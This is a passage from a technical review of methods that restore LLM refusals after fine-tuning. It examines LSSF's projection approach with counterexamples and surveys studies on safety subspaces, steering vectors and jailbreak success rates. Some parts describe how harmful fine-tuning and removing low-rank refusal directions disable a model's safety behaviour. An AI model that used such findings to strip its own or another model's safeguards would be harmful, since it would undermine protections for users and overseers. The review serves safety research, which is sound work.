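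The term ‖P(τ − αδ)‖² is the mismatch inside the subspace, and it is smallest at

α = ⟨Pτ, Pδ⟩ / ‖Pδ‖².

Let s be the share of the drift's energy that lies in the subspace, and c the cosine of the angle between Pτ and Pδ. At the best α, the fraction of the drift's energy remaining is 1 − sc². If 90% of the drift's energy lies in the subspace and c is 0.5, the best correction leaves 77.5% of the total. If only 30% lies in the subspace, even a perfect match there (c = 1) leaves 70%. When c is negative, adding any amount of the correction makes the error larger.

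The cosine can be low even if all of the drift lies in the subspace, because P restricts only the output side of a weight change. Suppose the drift is given by τ = uv₁ᵀ and the safety vector is δ = uv₂ᵀ, where u, v₁ and v₂ have length one and v₁ is perpendicular to v₂. Both changes write to u and to nothing else, so they share their entire output subspace. Yet

‖uv₁ᵀ − αuv₂ᵀ‖² = 1 + α²,

which is smallest when α is zero. For an input along v₁, the damage stays as it was. For an input along v₂ there was no damage, and the correction pushes the output along u anyway, which could show up as a needless refusal. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional input space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size, so one shouldn't expect the inputs to match by luck.

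However, v₁ and v₂ don't have to be parallel for the changes to cancel in practice. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that harmful requests only produce inputs with two equal coordinates, (t, t). Both changes then write t times u. With α = 1 they cancel exactly on every harmful request, although the error in the weights still has a squared size of 2. So the drift and the correction need to respond alike only to the inputs that occur. (The error formula also covers this case if one multiplies every weight change by the matrix of inputs X.) This condition is easier to meet than being parallel, and the LSSF experiments made it easier still by drawing the harmful examples for both the drift and the correction from the same dataset.

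Researchers could estimate both s and c by fine-tuning a model twice on the same task, once with harmful examples mixed in and once without, and treating the difference between the two updates as an estimate of −τ. This would miss any drift that the harmless data cause, and random differences between training runs would add noise, but it would quantify the claim. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a measurement. They rely on a proof and on the behaviour of the repaired models.

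### The proof in LSSF's appendix

The proof is meant to show that the best low-rank approximation of the aligned weights has the same low-rank subspace as the safety vector. With W for the aligned weight matrix and X for its inputs while the model refuses harmful requests, the argument runs as follows:

1. Write W = W_unsafe + τ + τ̂. Here τ is the safety-related part of the safety vector, and τ̂ is a part that suppresses general ability. This is a definition, and one can always split W this way.
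2. Look for the matrix Ŵ of rank r that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖². By the Eckart–Young theorem, it keeps the r largest singular components of the outputs WX. This is correct.
3. The largest components are the ones that come from τ. The theorem gives no reason to think so. WX also contains W_unsafe X, everything the layer would have computed without the safety training, and this is usually much larger.
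4. Because τ̂ has no effect on safety, it does not become a principal component of WX. Zhou and colleagues only assert this, and as explained earlier, a component can be large without affecting safety.
5. Ŵ therefore contains τ and leaves out τ̂, so it shares its subspace with the safety vector. This doesn't follow even if everything before it is true. The safety vector is τ + τ̂, and its output directions generally include those of τ̂, which Ŵ is supposed to lack.

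A small example shows how the argument can fail. Let the calibration inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

W_unsafe = [[10, 0], [0, 1]], τ = [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], τ̂ = [[−2, 0], [0, 0]].

The aligned matrix is W = [[8, 0], [0, 1.5]]. With r = 1, the projector keeps the output direction (1, 0), where the layer's outputs are largest. Projecting the safety vector gives [[−2, 0], [0, 0]]. This equals τ̂, the part the projection was supposed to remove, and none of τ remains.

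Real layers should do better than this, because LSSF keeps hundreds of directions in some matrices and so is unlikely to lose all of τ. Zhou and colleagues could also argue that the calibration inputs come from refusals, while τ̂ may act mostly on other inputs, such as those from writing code. Then τ̂X would be small, and the projector might well leave it out. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about particular models, and the Eckart–Young theorem can't prove or refute it.

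The proof also does not establish that drift from later fine-tuning and its correction share a subspace, because it covers only the aligned model and its safety vector. The paper uses the symbol τ_safe for the safety-related part of the safety vector in the proof, and again for the drift from later fine-tuning where it splits the update. The shared symbol makes these two matrices look interchangeable, but no step of the argument connects them. For the shared-subspace claim, Zhou and colleagues refer to their description of how they build the projector, which does not discuss drift.

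They also say they observed that the subspace stays stable during fine-tuning. Checking this would require computing the directions U again from the fine-tuned model and comparing the two sets, but they compute U only from the aligned model.

### What the repaired models can show

LSSF restored refusals after three different fine-tuning tasks. This is consistent with its correction cancelling the drift but doesn't prove it, because a correction can restore refusals without cancelling anything. Suppose that for some harmful request, the aligned model scores refusing 2 points above complying. Drift lowers this margin by 5 points, to −3, and the model complies. A correction that works through entirely different directions and adds 6 points brings the margin to +3, so the model refuses again even though all of the drift is still in its weights.

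This second account, which we might call compensation, fits some of the evidence better than cancellation does. Under compensation, the correction only has to be large enough to restore refusal, rather than about as large as the drift, as cancellation requires. That would explain why the repaired models refused at similar rates however much harmful data the fine-tuning set contained. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but is outweighed by a stronger compliance signal, which also suggests that a strong enough push toward refusal would work.

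Zhou and colleagues added the projected part of a safety vector to the original Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the model refused more harmful requests while its general scores held steady. They conclude that the principal components of the safety vector share a subspace with the main safety drift. The experiment doesn't test this, because the model had not been fine-tuned on a new task and so had no drift. It is evidence about whether projection can remove unwanted side effects from a safety vector.

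They also plot 2,500 randomly sampled entries of the safety vector for one MLP matrix, before and after projection. Lowering the entropy threshold η keeps fewer directions, which makes the plot smoother and shrinks the values towards zero. They interpret this as removing redundant information and revealing a structured part of the network. But a projector onto random directions would produce a similar plot, because keeping fewer directions leaves less energy, and the entries of a low-rank matrix always form regular patterns, since every column is a mixture of the same few vectors.

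A more direct test would add the part of the safety vector that LSSF discards, (I − P)δ, to the fine-tuned model, scaled to the same length as Pδ. If it restored refusals as well as Pδ does, the retained directions would have no special role in the repair.

### Measurements in the weights

Springer and colleagues come closer to testing this claim by measuring how much of a fine-tuning update falls into an alignment subspace. They use Fisher information to define this subspace as the directions in which small weight changes most strongly alter the model's output probabilities. They flatten each weight change into one long vector before comparing. Under this measure, the changes uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ from the earlier example would count as orthogonal, so a high overlap requires a match in both inputs and outputs.

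Fine-tuning on each of seven datasets made the models more harmful, but by very different amounts. For full fine-tuning, this score separated the dangerous tasks from the safe ones. Some datasets with no apparent harmful content still damaged safety when their updates overlapped strongly with the subspace. This supports the idea that damage tends to involve particular directions, though seven datasets is a small sample for establishing a general pattern. The results also don't show whether a safety vector lies in those same directions.

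*LoX* hypothesizes that fine-tuning counteracts the top components of the safety update. Its metrics project the columns of a weight change, so they measure which output directions the change uses but not whether it opposes the safety update. A negative inner product between the fine-tuning update and the top components would be better evidence of opposition. The inner product also depends on input directions, since ⟨uv₁ᵀ, uv₂ᵀ⟩ is zero whenever v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, even if both matrices share the output direction u.

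*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2025) reports evidence against a shared safety subspace. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning move the same behaviour in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, we would expect their updates to overlap there. The paper instead found the strongest overlap between harmful and useful updates.

### Evidence from activations

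Some studies have looked for low-dimensional structure in the activations instead. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a vision-language model, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist stereotypes. They then tested it on 250 unrelated questions about ordinary images. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (aligned) to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers per question. Fine-tuning with a rank-128 LoRA raised the average score from 1.4 to 70.7, and even a rank-8 LoRA raised it to 39.1.

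Gulati and Raval measured how many dimensions the misaligned behaviour occupies by computing the SVD of the fine-tuned model's activations at the final token. About ten components accounted for 60 to 70% of the variance, whatever the rank of the LoRA. They conclude that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. They decomposed the activations of the fine-tuned model, not the difference between those activations and the base model's. Ten components may hold most of the variance because language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others on almost any text. They had recorded the base model's activations on the same prompts, so they could easily have isolated what fine-tuning changed by decomposing the difference.

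Gulati and Raval tried to repair the model by averaging that difference over many prompts and subtracting the result from the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated answers. At the best layer and strength, the misalignment score fell from 70.7 to 50.4, which undid about 29% of the increase. Adding the vector instead raised the score to 79.2, so the direction affects the behaviour. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another domain worked better, lowering the score to 40.8. The average difference is a single direction, so removing all ten components might still work. Gulati and Raval suggest ablating the subspace as future work.

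Steering vectors provide a cleaner test of whether different kinds of damage have something in common. A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to a model's activations at one layer to change its behaviour, for example to make it more or less inclined to seek power. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied three such behaviours: power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The vectors also made the models easier to jailbreak. Li and Kasneci wanted to find the part of each vector v that caused this side effect and remove it with

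v* = v − rrᵀv,

where r is a vector of length one. The matrix I − rrᵀ is the complement of a rank-one projector. Their method, CAST, learns r by training. It rewards refusals of harmful requests, with constraints that v* must keep the intended steering effect and must not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The vector is then rescaled to its original length.

The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three behaviours and seven types of request, six of which are jailbreak attacks. For comparison, Li and Kasneci also removed the model's refusal direction, a single direction that earlier research had linked to refusal.

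| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing a single learned direction from a given steering vector undid nearly all of the damage it caused and left the steered behaviour largely intact. Removing two, four or eight directions from a power-seeking vector didn't clearly help more. Removing the known refusal direction worked much less well, so a direction that controls refusals isn't necessarily the one through which a particular change damages them.

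Li and Kasneci then compared the directions they had learned for the three behaviours. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, depending on the model and the pair. These are all far above what random directions would give, but one direction captures 71% of the other's energy at a similarity of 0.84 and only 6% at 0.24. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because every direction was trained on the same kinds of harmful prompts to protect the same list of refusal words.

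They interpret the similarities as evidence of a common subspace. But any three directions fit into a three-dimensional subspace, so a better test is whether that subspace also covers the damage from a new steering vector. They ran a limited version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B with a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering with it raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points. Removing the average of the three earlier directions cut that increase by a little over half, to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model.

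LSSF's correction resembles the averaged direction because it is computed once and then applied to every fine-tuned model. By analogy, it might repair the damage that different fine-tuning tasks have in common but miss the damage specific to each task. The comparison with the individually learned direction needs some care, because a vector that makes a model safer than it was without steering does more than avoid damage. CAST's training objective rewards extra refusals, so removing r may work partly by leaving a vector that promotes refusing.

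### From activations to weights

A shared direction in activation space is weaker evidence for LSSF than it may seem. A steering vector adds the same amount for every input, so if two steering vectors point along the same direction, subtracting one can always cancel the other. The effect of a weight change depends on the input, so two weight changes can write to the same direction without cancelling. For example, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ both write to u, but in amounts that depend on different input directions, v₁ and v₂.

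The rank of a weight change also doesn't determine how many dimensions the activations change in. For example, if Δ is a tenth of the 2×2 identity matrix, it has full rank. But if all inputs lie along (1, 0), then ΔX lies along (1, 0) too, so the activations change in only one dimension. Conversely, a rank-one change in an early layer can change later activations in many directions, because the steps in between are non-linear.

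Steering also acts on the residual stream, the running vector that every transformer block reads from and adds to. Of the seven weight matrices in a Llama block, only the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write to it directly. The outputs of the other five, such as the attention queries, belong to separate spaces inside the block. So even if we were certain that the residual stream had a safety subspace, it would be little help in choosing which output directions to keep in those five matrices.

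Wei and colleagues found that protecting safety-critical weights did not stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety, which suggests that some of the drift lies outside those weights. They protected individual weights rather than output directions, so their result doesn't give an estimate of ‖(I − P)τ‖². If part of the drift also lies outside the directions that LSSF keeps, LSSF's correction can't cancel that part at any strength. The high refusal rates of the repaired models would then have to come at least partly from a push towards refusal that outweighs the remaining damage.

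## Is the safety subspace separate from general ability?

Safety drift and its correction could share a subspace that isn't specific to safety. Suppose a layer writes all its outputs, whether refusals or recipes, to the same 100 directions. A projector onto those directions would keep all of the drift and the correction, so the repair could work. But it would also keep everything in the safety vector that harms other abilities. Projection can protect those abilities only if refusals depend on some directions that those abilities don't depend on.

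### Refusal directions outside the utility directions

The best evidence for separation comes from Wei and colleagues. The strongest directions that ActSVD finds for refusals also carry general ability, so the researchers ran it a second time on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, after filtering out anything related to safety. This gave them two projectors for each weight matrix W. Πˢ keeps the leading output directions for refusals, and Πᵘ keeps those for ordinary answers, which they call utility. They then isolated

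ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW.

Here Πˢ keeps the part of W's output that lies along the refusal directions, and I − Πᵘ removes any of that part that lies along the utility directions. For example, if Πˢ keeps the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Πᵘ keeps (1, 0), an output of (0.6, 0.8) splits into (0.6, 0), which counts as utility, and (0, 0.8), which counts as specific to safety.

Since Πᵘ(I − Πᵘ) = 0, the isolated part's output has no component in the utility directions, so, as expected, removing it from a layer barely changes ordinary answers. Experiments on Llama-2-chat showed that refusals do depend on it. With an isolated part of rank below 100, out of 4,096, removed, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use and over 90% under two kinds of attack, while its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed at 0.58. The 13-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

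This is the basis for the claim that about 2.5% of the ranks are critical to safety. The researchers set this figure as a ceiling when they compared methods, and they searched many combinations of subspace sizes within it. So the result means that refusals can depend on a small part of the weights, not that safety has a hundred dimensions.

The tests could also miss some damage to the model. All six general tasks are multiple choice, so they wouldn't detect damage to its writing. An attack counted as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases, so some incoherent responses would count as successes. Freezing the weights that refusals depend on didn't protect refusals from fine-tuning. With 48% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised attack success to 0.94, the same as with nothing frozen.

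### Adding safety with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and added safety to a model. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, without any general data, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. In the table, attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

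| Model | Version | Attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.1% | 70.4 | 7.65 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 67.2 | 6.64 |
| | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5 | 7.64 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 18.3% | 54.5 | 7.43 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 9.3 | 6.06 |
| | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 56.7% | 56.8 | 6.55 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 6.3 | 3.08 |
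| | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4 | 6.20 |

LoRA made all three models much safer with little loss of general ability. The MMLU scores of 9.3 and 6.3 after full fine-tuning are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so those models must often have failed to give a valid answer, rather than simply forgotten facts. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models frequently refused harmless instructions. Much of what LoRA preserved was therefore probably the willingness to answer.

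To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the input directions of the safety update Δ with those of the original weights W₀. Let the columns of V_Δ and V₀ be the leading right singular vectors of the two matrices. If V_ΔᵀV₀ = 0, then Δx = 0 for every input x in the span of V₀, so the update doesn't change the layer's response to those inputs. They took eight directions from each matrix and measured similarity by the largest of the 64 pairwise cosines. They reported the five weight matrices with the highest similarity in each model. The values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

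The low values are less informative than they look, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions would be about 0.04, and the highest value across about 200 such matrices would be about 0.06. LoRA starts close to this random case because the input directions of BA all lie in the span of the rows of A, which begin as random vectors. If training moves A only a little, the update will be nearly orthogonal to almost anything, whatever the model learns.

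Training seems to matter somewhat, since LoRAs trained on 4,000 finance or programming examples had higher similarities than the safety LoRA and did more damage to general performance. This might mean that safety is unusually separable, or that refusing is easy to learn and requires A to change less.

Eight directions are also a tiny part of W₀. A full-rank matrix with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 input directions, which together span the whole space, so no non-zero update can be orthogonal to all of them. Whether an update interferes depends on the inputs the layer receives. Mou and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. These activation changes are better evidence that the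 update is selective than the cosines are.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* presents the main case against separation. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues studied five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they took the SVD of the alignment update, which is the difference between the published chat model and its base model, and built a projector P from the top k output directions. One control, "random-k", uses k output directions drawn at random from the same SVD, and the other, "random", uses directions from a random matrix.

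They fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They then kept only the projected part PΔ of each update and added it back to the chat model. If the leading alignment directions were specific to safety, they should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update, and projection should affect harmfulness much more than maths.

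The share of each update's energy that the projector kept, however, was about the same for maths and harmful data and for all three kinds of subspace, and it grew linearly with k. So neither update tended to lie along the leading alignment directions more than along others.

Behaviour did depend on the choice of directions. The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of fine-tuning's effect remained when the projector kept half of the directions. Accuracy on GSM8K measures maths ability, and GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

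| Model | Maths gain kept: top-k | Maths gain kept: random-k | Harmfulness increase kept: top-k | Harmfulness increase kept: random-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

In every model, the leading directions kept more of the effects of both useful and harmful training than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the leading directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful training alike.

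"Alike" may be too strong. In four of the five models, the leading directions had a larger advantage over random directions for harmfulness than for maths. In Llama-2, they kept 2.5 times as much of the increase in harmfulness as random directions did, but only 1.2 times as much of the maths gain. The accuracies are rounded to two decimals, so some of the maths percentages are rough (for Qwen-2.5 7B, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy changes the percentage by 14 points), and a 1-to-5 harmfulness rating isn't comparable with an accuracy. The results are still consistent with a moderate connection between these directions and safety, but they rule out a subspace that affects only safety.

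The researchers repeated the experiment with a second candidate, the update from fine-tuning a base model on only the safe answers in BeaverTails. They wanted to isolate safety from the other things that a chat model learns, but the training taught the models too little refusal for the update to be a good place to look for refusal directions. Llama-2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat version, and Llama-3.2's fell from 4.13 to 3.41.

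### Removing directions from a mixed update

A developer is more likely to face training data that are mostly useful but include some harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the leading alignment directions from the update by keeping (I − P)Δ. They report that harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the leading directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones but hurt maths more, so in these results filtering by alignment directions is slightly worse than filtering at random.

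The published table doesn't clearly support that description. Its caption labels the projection as parallel, meaning PΔ, and the scores rise with the fraction of directions, from near the original chat model's level to near the fully fine-tuned model's. One would expect this from keeping directions rather than removing them. For Qwen-2.5 3B, the scores at a fraction of 0.75 correspond to 58% of the maths gain and 56% of the increase in harmfulness. Maths and harmfulness rise together here, but if the caption is right, the table doesn't report the removal experiment.

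Some of the scores also look wrong. For Llama-2, six of the ten harmfulness scores for the random controls are identical to those in the earlier experiment, where the fine-tuning data were purely harmful. Scores from models trained on such different data would rarely match this often to two decimals. Until someone checks these numbers, the experiment with separate updates is safer to rely on.

Projection didn't appear to have simply damaged the models. On the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed at about 61–62% and 64–65% under every projection, and the models refused only 3 to 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting in only one layer at a time, tested on ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, didn't separate safety from maths either. The results were similar when the researchers trained Llama-3.2 1B for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over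 another.

### Comparing the subspaces of different updates

The leading alignment directions might just be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the updates directly, using a measure of subspace overlap that they call mode subspace overlap (MSO). For two matrices V and W with d rows each, one chooses an energy threshold η and takes the smallest number of leading output directions that reaches it, k_V for one matrix and k_W for the other. With these directions as the columns of Q_V and Q_W,

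MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W).

The value is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller one lies within the larger. For random subspaces, the expected value is

max(k_V, k_W) / d.

This follows from the baseline for energy shares, because MSO is the average share of energy that the directions of the smaller subspace keep when projected onto the larger one.

The baseline overlap can be high. In a four-dimensional space, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) has an overlap of 0.6² = 0.36 with the plane of the first two coordinates. This is less than the expected overlap for a random direction, which is 2/4 = 0.5.

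All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. A safety subspace should have shown up in the overlap between the alignment and harmful updates, but that overlap was not the strongest in any layer of any model. In the safety-tuned models, maths training and safety training overlapped most, well above the overlap between harmful training and safety training.

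Factors other than safety could explain these rankings. The maths and harmful updates both start from the same chat model and come from a single pass of training with the same optimiser and learning rate. The alignment update starts from a different model and comes from a company's much longer training. The two short updates would probably resemble each other more, whatever they taught. This doesn't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where maths and safety training have different starting points. But those models had barely learned to refuse, so their update may mostly reflect learning to answer questions in a chat format, which maths training also involves.

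MSO can also be high when two updates differ in a small but important way. If two updates have 100 leading directions each and share 99 of them, the overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. Like a projector, MSO doesn't depend on sign, so an update and its negative have an overlap of 1.

The same caveat applies to the experiment on activations. Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on maths prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each set. Sometimes a harmful set overlapped more with the maths prompts than with the other harmful set. This is evidence against a large region of activation space that only harmful prompts use, but a single refusal direction could easily exist despite that much overlap. The researchers accept that steering along such directions can control refusals in a given model,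 but they dispute the stronger assumption that the directions form a stable subspace that can be edited without affecting anything else.

### Overlap between different kinds of refusal

Different safety behaviors might also not be separable from each other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied five categories of requests that models refuse, including deception, sexual content and copyright infringement. For each request, they recorded a model's activations under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and took the difference. They used the two leading directions of these differences within each category as that category's subspace. They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of the word "REFUSE"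 minus that of "COMPLY".

Removing a category's subspace changed the margin for other categories almost as much as for its own:

| Model | Average change, own category | Average change, other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 |

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the deception subspace strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but removing the sexual-content subspace had little effect on refusals of deception. Removing two random directions changed the margin 147 to 319 times less. This is a weak control because two random directions out of about 4,000 hold only about 0.05% of a random activation's energy, so removing them changes almost nothing. Two high-variance directions unrelated to refusal would have been a fairer comparison.

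Sharma and colleagues also divided some pairs of subspaces into shared and private directions. In Llama-3-8B, removing the direction shared by deception and sexual content made the model more likely to refuse, raising the refusal margin by about 0.9 for both categories. Removing the directions private to sexual content raised it by about 2.7, so the shared direction doesn't account for most of the effect.

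They also found that the overlap between two subspaces only weakly predicted the effect of removing one of them. Across 720 combinations of category pair, direction of influence and layer in the three models, the rank correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was about 0.24. Effects tended to be large when the two subspaces overlapped and the removed one also lay close to the directions that track the model's decision to refuse or comply. Two subspaces can therefore overlap a lot without much interference, and low overlap doesn't rule out side effects.

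This study compares kinds of refusal with each other. It is evidence that they aren't neatly separate, but because it doesn't measure general ability, it doesn't show whether refusal as a whole is separate from skills such as arithmetic.

### Later evidence

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests whether methods for locating safety-related weights find the same regions when given different datasets, and concludes that safety is unlikely to reside in separable subspaces. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise interprets the literature as showing that safety is spread across many directions. The first paper also gives a reason to doubt complete separation, which is that a model must understand a harmful request to refuse it, and understanding requests is a general ability. However, that argument applies to everything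 the model needs in order to refuse, and a small set of directions could still determine the final decision.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace that is often negatively correlated with the utility subspace. Safety and utility training would then push in opposite ways along some of the same directions. The paper's method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, removes only the parts of the utility gradient that conflict with safety. An unsigned measure such as MSO would count this conflict as overlap.

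Two other papers test whether a safety subspace stays the same across tasks. *SafeAnchor* (2026) tracked a safety subspace in the query matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat while adapting the model to several domains in turn. The average cosine between the subspace's directions before and after each adaptation was at least 0.87, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. This supports reusing one set of directions across tasks. It doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety, because a subspace that also carries general ability could be just as stable.

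*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found much less in common. For each of eight domains, it compares a LoRA trained on that domain with one trained on the same data plus safety examples, and treats the difference as that domain's correction. The corrections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 between domains, but the effect of safety on activations was similar across domains. The paper concludes that no fixed direction in the weights can repair an arbitrary LoRA. If so, this would be a problem for both LSSF and Safe LoRA.

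However, the differences may contain a lot besides safety. The two LoRAs for the same domain had an average cosine similarity of only 0.207. If both have length 1, the difference between them has length √(2 − 2 × 0.207) ≈ 1.26, which is longer than either update. Much of that difference could be ordinary variation between two training runs, which would hide a smaller correction shared by the domains.

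### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things and only one of them removes the utility directions first.

| Study | What it compares | Utility directions removed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Layer outputs on refusals and on ordinary answers | Yes |
| Mou and colleagues | Input directions of a new safety update and of the original weights | No |
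| Ponkshe and colleagues | Output directions of alignment, safety, maths and harmful updates, and activations on different prompts | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Activations for different kinds of refusal | No |

The findings of Wei's and Ponkshe's groups can both be true. Suppose a layer's outputs during refusals have 99% of their energy along a direction g and 1% along a perpendicular direction s, while its outputs during ordinary answers lie entirely along g. The leading direction is g in both cases, so an overlap measure based on one direction gives 1, and the two kinds of output look inseparable. Removing g, as Wei's method does, leaves s. If whether the model refuses depends on s, refusal has its own direction, even though most of the layer's output energy during a refusal lies along g, which ordinary answers also use.

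The groups also define utility differently. Wei and colleagues mean what the model could already do, while Ponkshe and colleagues mean the maths that the model learned during fine-tuning. Stable MMLU scores suggest that the projections Ponkshe and colleagues used hardly affected the model's older abilities. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether a filter can keep new skills while removing new harm. A method like LSSF has to preserve both old and new abilities.

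Ponkshe and colleagues' findings challenge Safe LoRA more directly than they challenge LSSF. Their projectors, like Safe LoRA's, come from changes in the weights and filter the fine-tuning update. LSSF, which they didn't test, takes its directions from activations and projects the safety vector.

Entanglement is still a concern for LSSF, because its projector corresponds to Πˢ alone. In the example, the projector would keep g first, and would keep s only if the retained rank were high enough. Any part of the safety vector that writes to g would pass through, even if it had nothing to do with refusing.

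Researchers could measure how serious this is by building a second projector, Πᵘ, from ordinary answers and comparing its overlap with LSSF's projector, Πˢ, to the overlap expected by chance. The chance overlap would be about 0.3 in some value matrices, because LSSF appears to keep so many of their directions. Researchers could also replace Πˢ with (I − Πᵘ)Πˢ, so that the correction writes nothing to the directions that ordinary answers use most. If the repaired models still refused harmful requests, LSSF would not need those directions. If refusals stayed weak even at higher correction strengths, the repair would probably depend on them.

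## How projection limits interference and what it lets through

A projector restricts the output directions a correction can change, whether or not those directions are specific to safety. This limits how much the correction can overlap with what the model learned from a new task, but it does much less to control which inputs trigger the correction.

### Overlap in the weights

Let τ now be the part of a fine-tuning update that teaches a weight matrix its new task, and let Pδ be the projected safety vector. Since P is symmetric and P² = P,

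⟨Pδ, τ⟩ = ⟨PPδ, τ⟩ = ⟨Pδ, Pτ⟩.

Only the part of τ inside the subspace can overlap with the projected correction Pδ. The correction partly reverses the task update if its inner product with τ is negative, and exaggerates the update if it is positive. The absolute cosine between Pδ and τ is at most ‖Pτ‖ / ‖τ‖, the square root of the share of τ's energy in the subspace. If the subspace holds 4% of that energy, the absolute cosine is at most 0.2.

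This ceiling is low only when P keeps few directions or the task update lies mostly outside them. In the value matrices where LSSF seems to keep about 30% of the directions, the ceiling would be 0.55 for a task update unrelated to those directions.

Projection can also increase the overlap between the safety vector and a task update. In the worked example from earlier sections, P keeps the output direction u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the safety vector is δ = [[3, 1], [1, −2]]. If the task update is τ = [[−1, 0], [3, 0]], then ⟨δ, τ⟩ = −3 + 3 = 0, so the full safety vector is orthogonal to τ. The projected vector is Pδ = [[2.4, −0.32], [1.8, −0.24]], and ⟨Pδ, τ⟩ = −2.4 + 5.4 = 3, giving a cosine similarity of 0.31. The overlap increases because δ has an overlap of 3 with τ inside the subspace and −3 outside it, and P removes only the part outside.

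### Which inputs trigger the correction

Even a correction that is orthogonal to the task update can change the model's answers on the task. For example, the outputs of the task update τ = [[−0.6, 0], [0.8, 0]] are always orthogonal to u₁, so ⟨Pδ, τ⟩ = 0. For the input (1, 0), this update adds a vector of length 1 to the layer's output, while the correction adds (2.4, 1.8), which has length 3.

In general, a correction αPδ shifts the output for a task input x by αPδx. The projector P acts on δx after the safety vector has already responded to x, so it limits the direction of the shift but doesn't prevent it. An input-side projector Q can prevent it, because δQ ignores every input that Q removes. With α = 1 and a Q that removes (0, 1), the shifts in the worked example have these lengths:

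| Correction | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| Pδ | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| PδQ | 3.00 | 0 |

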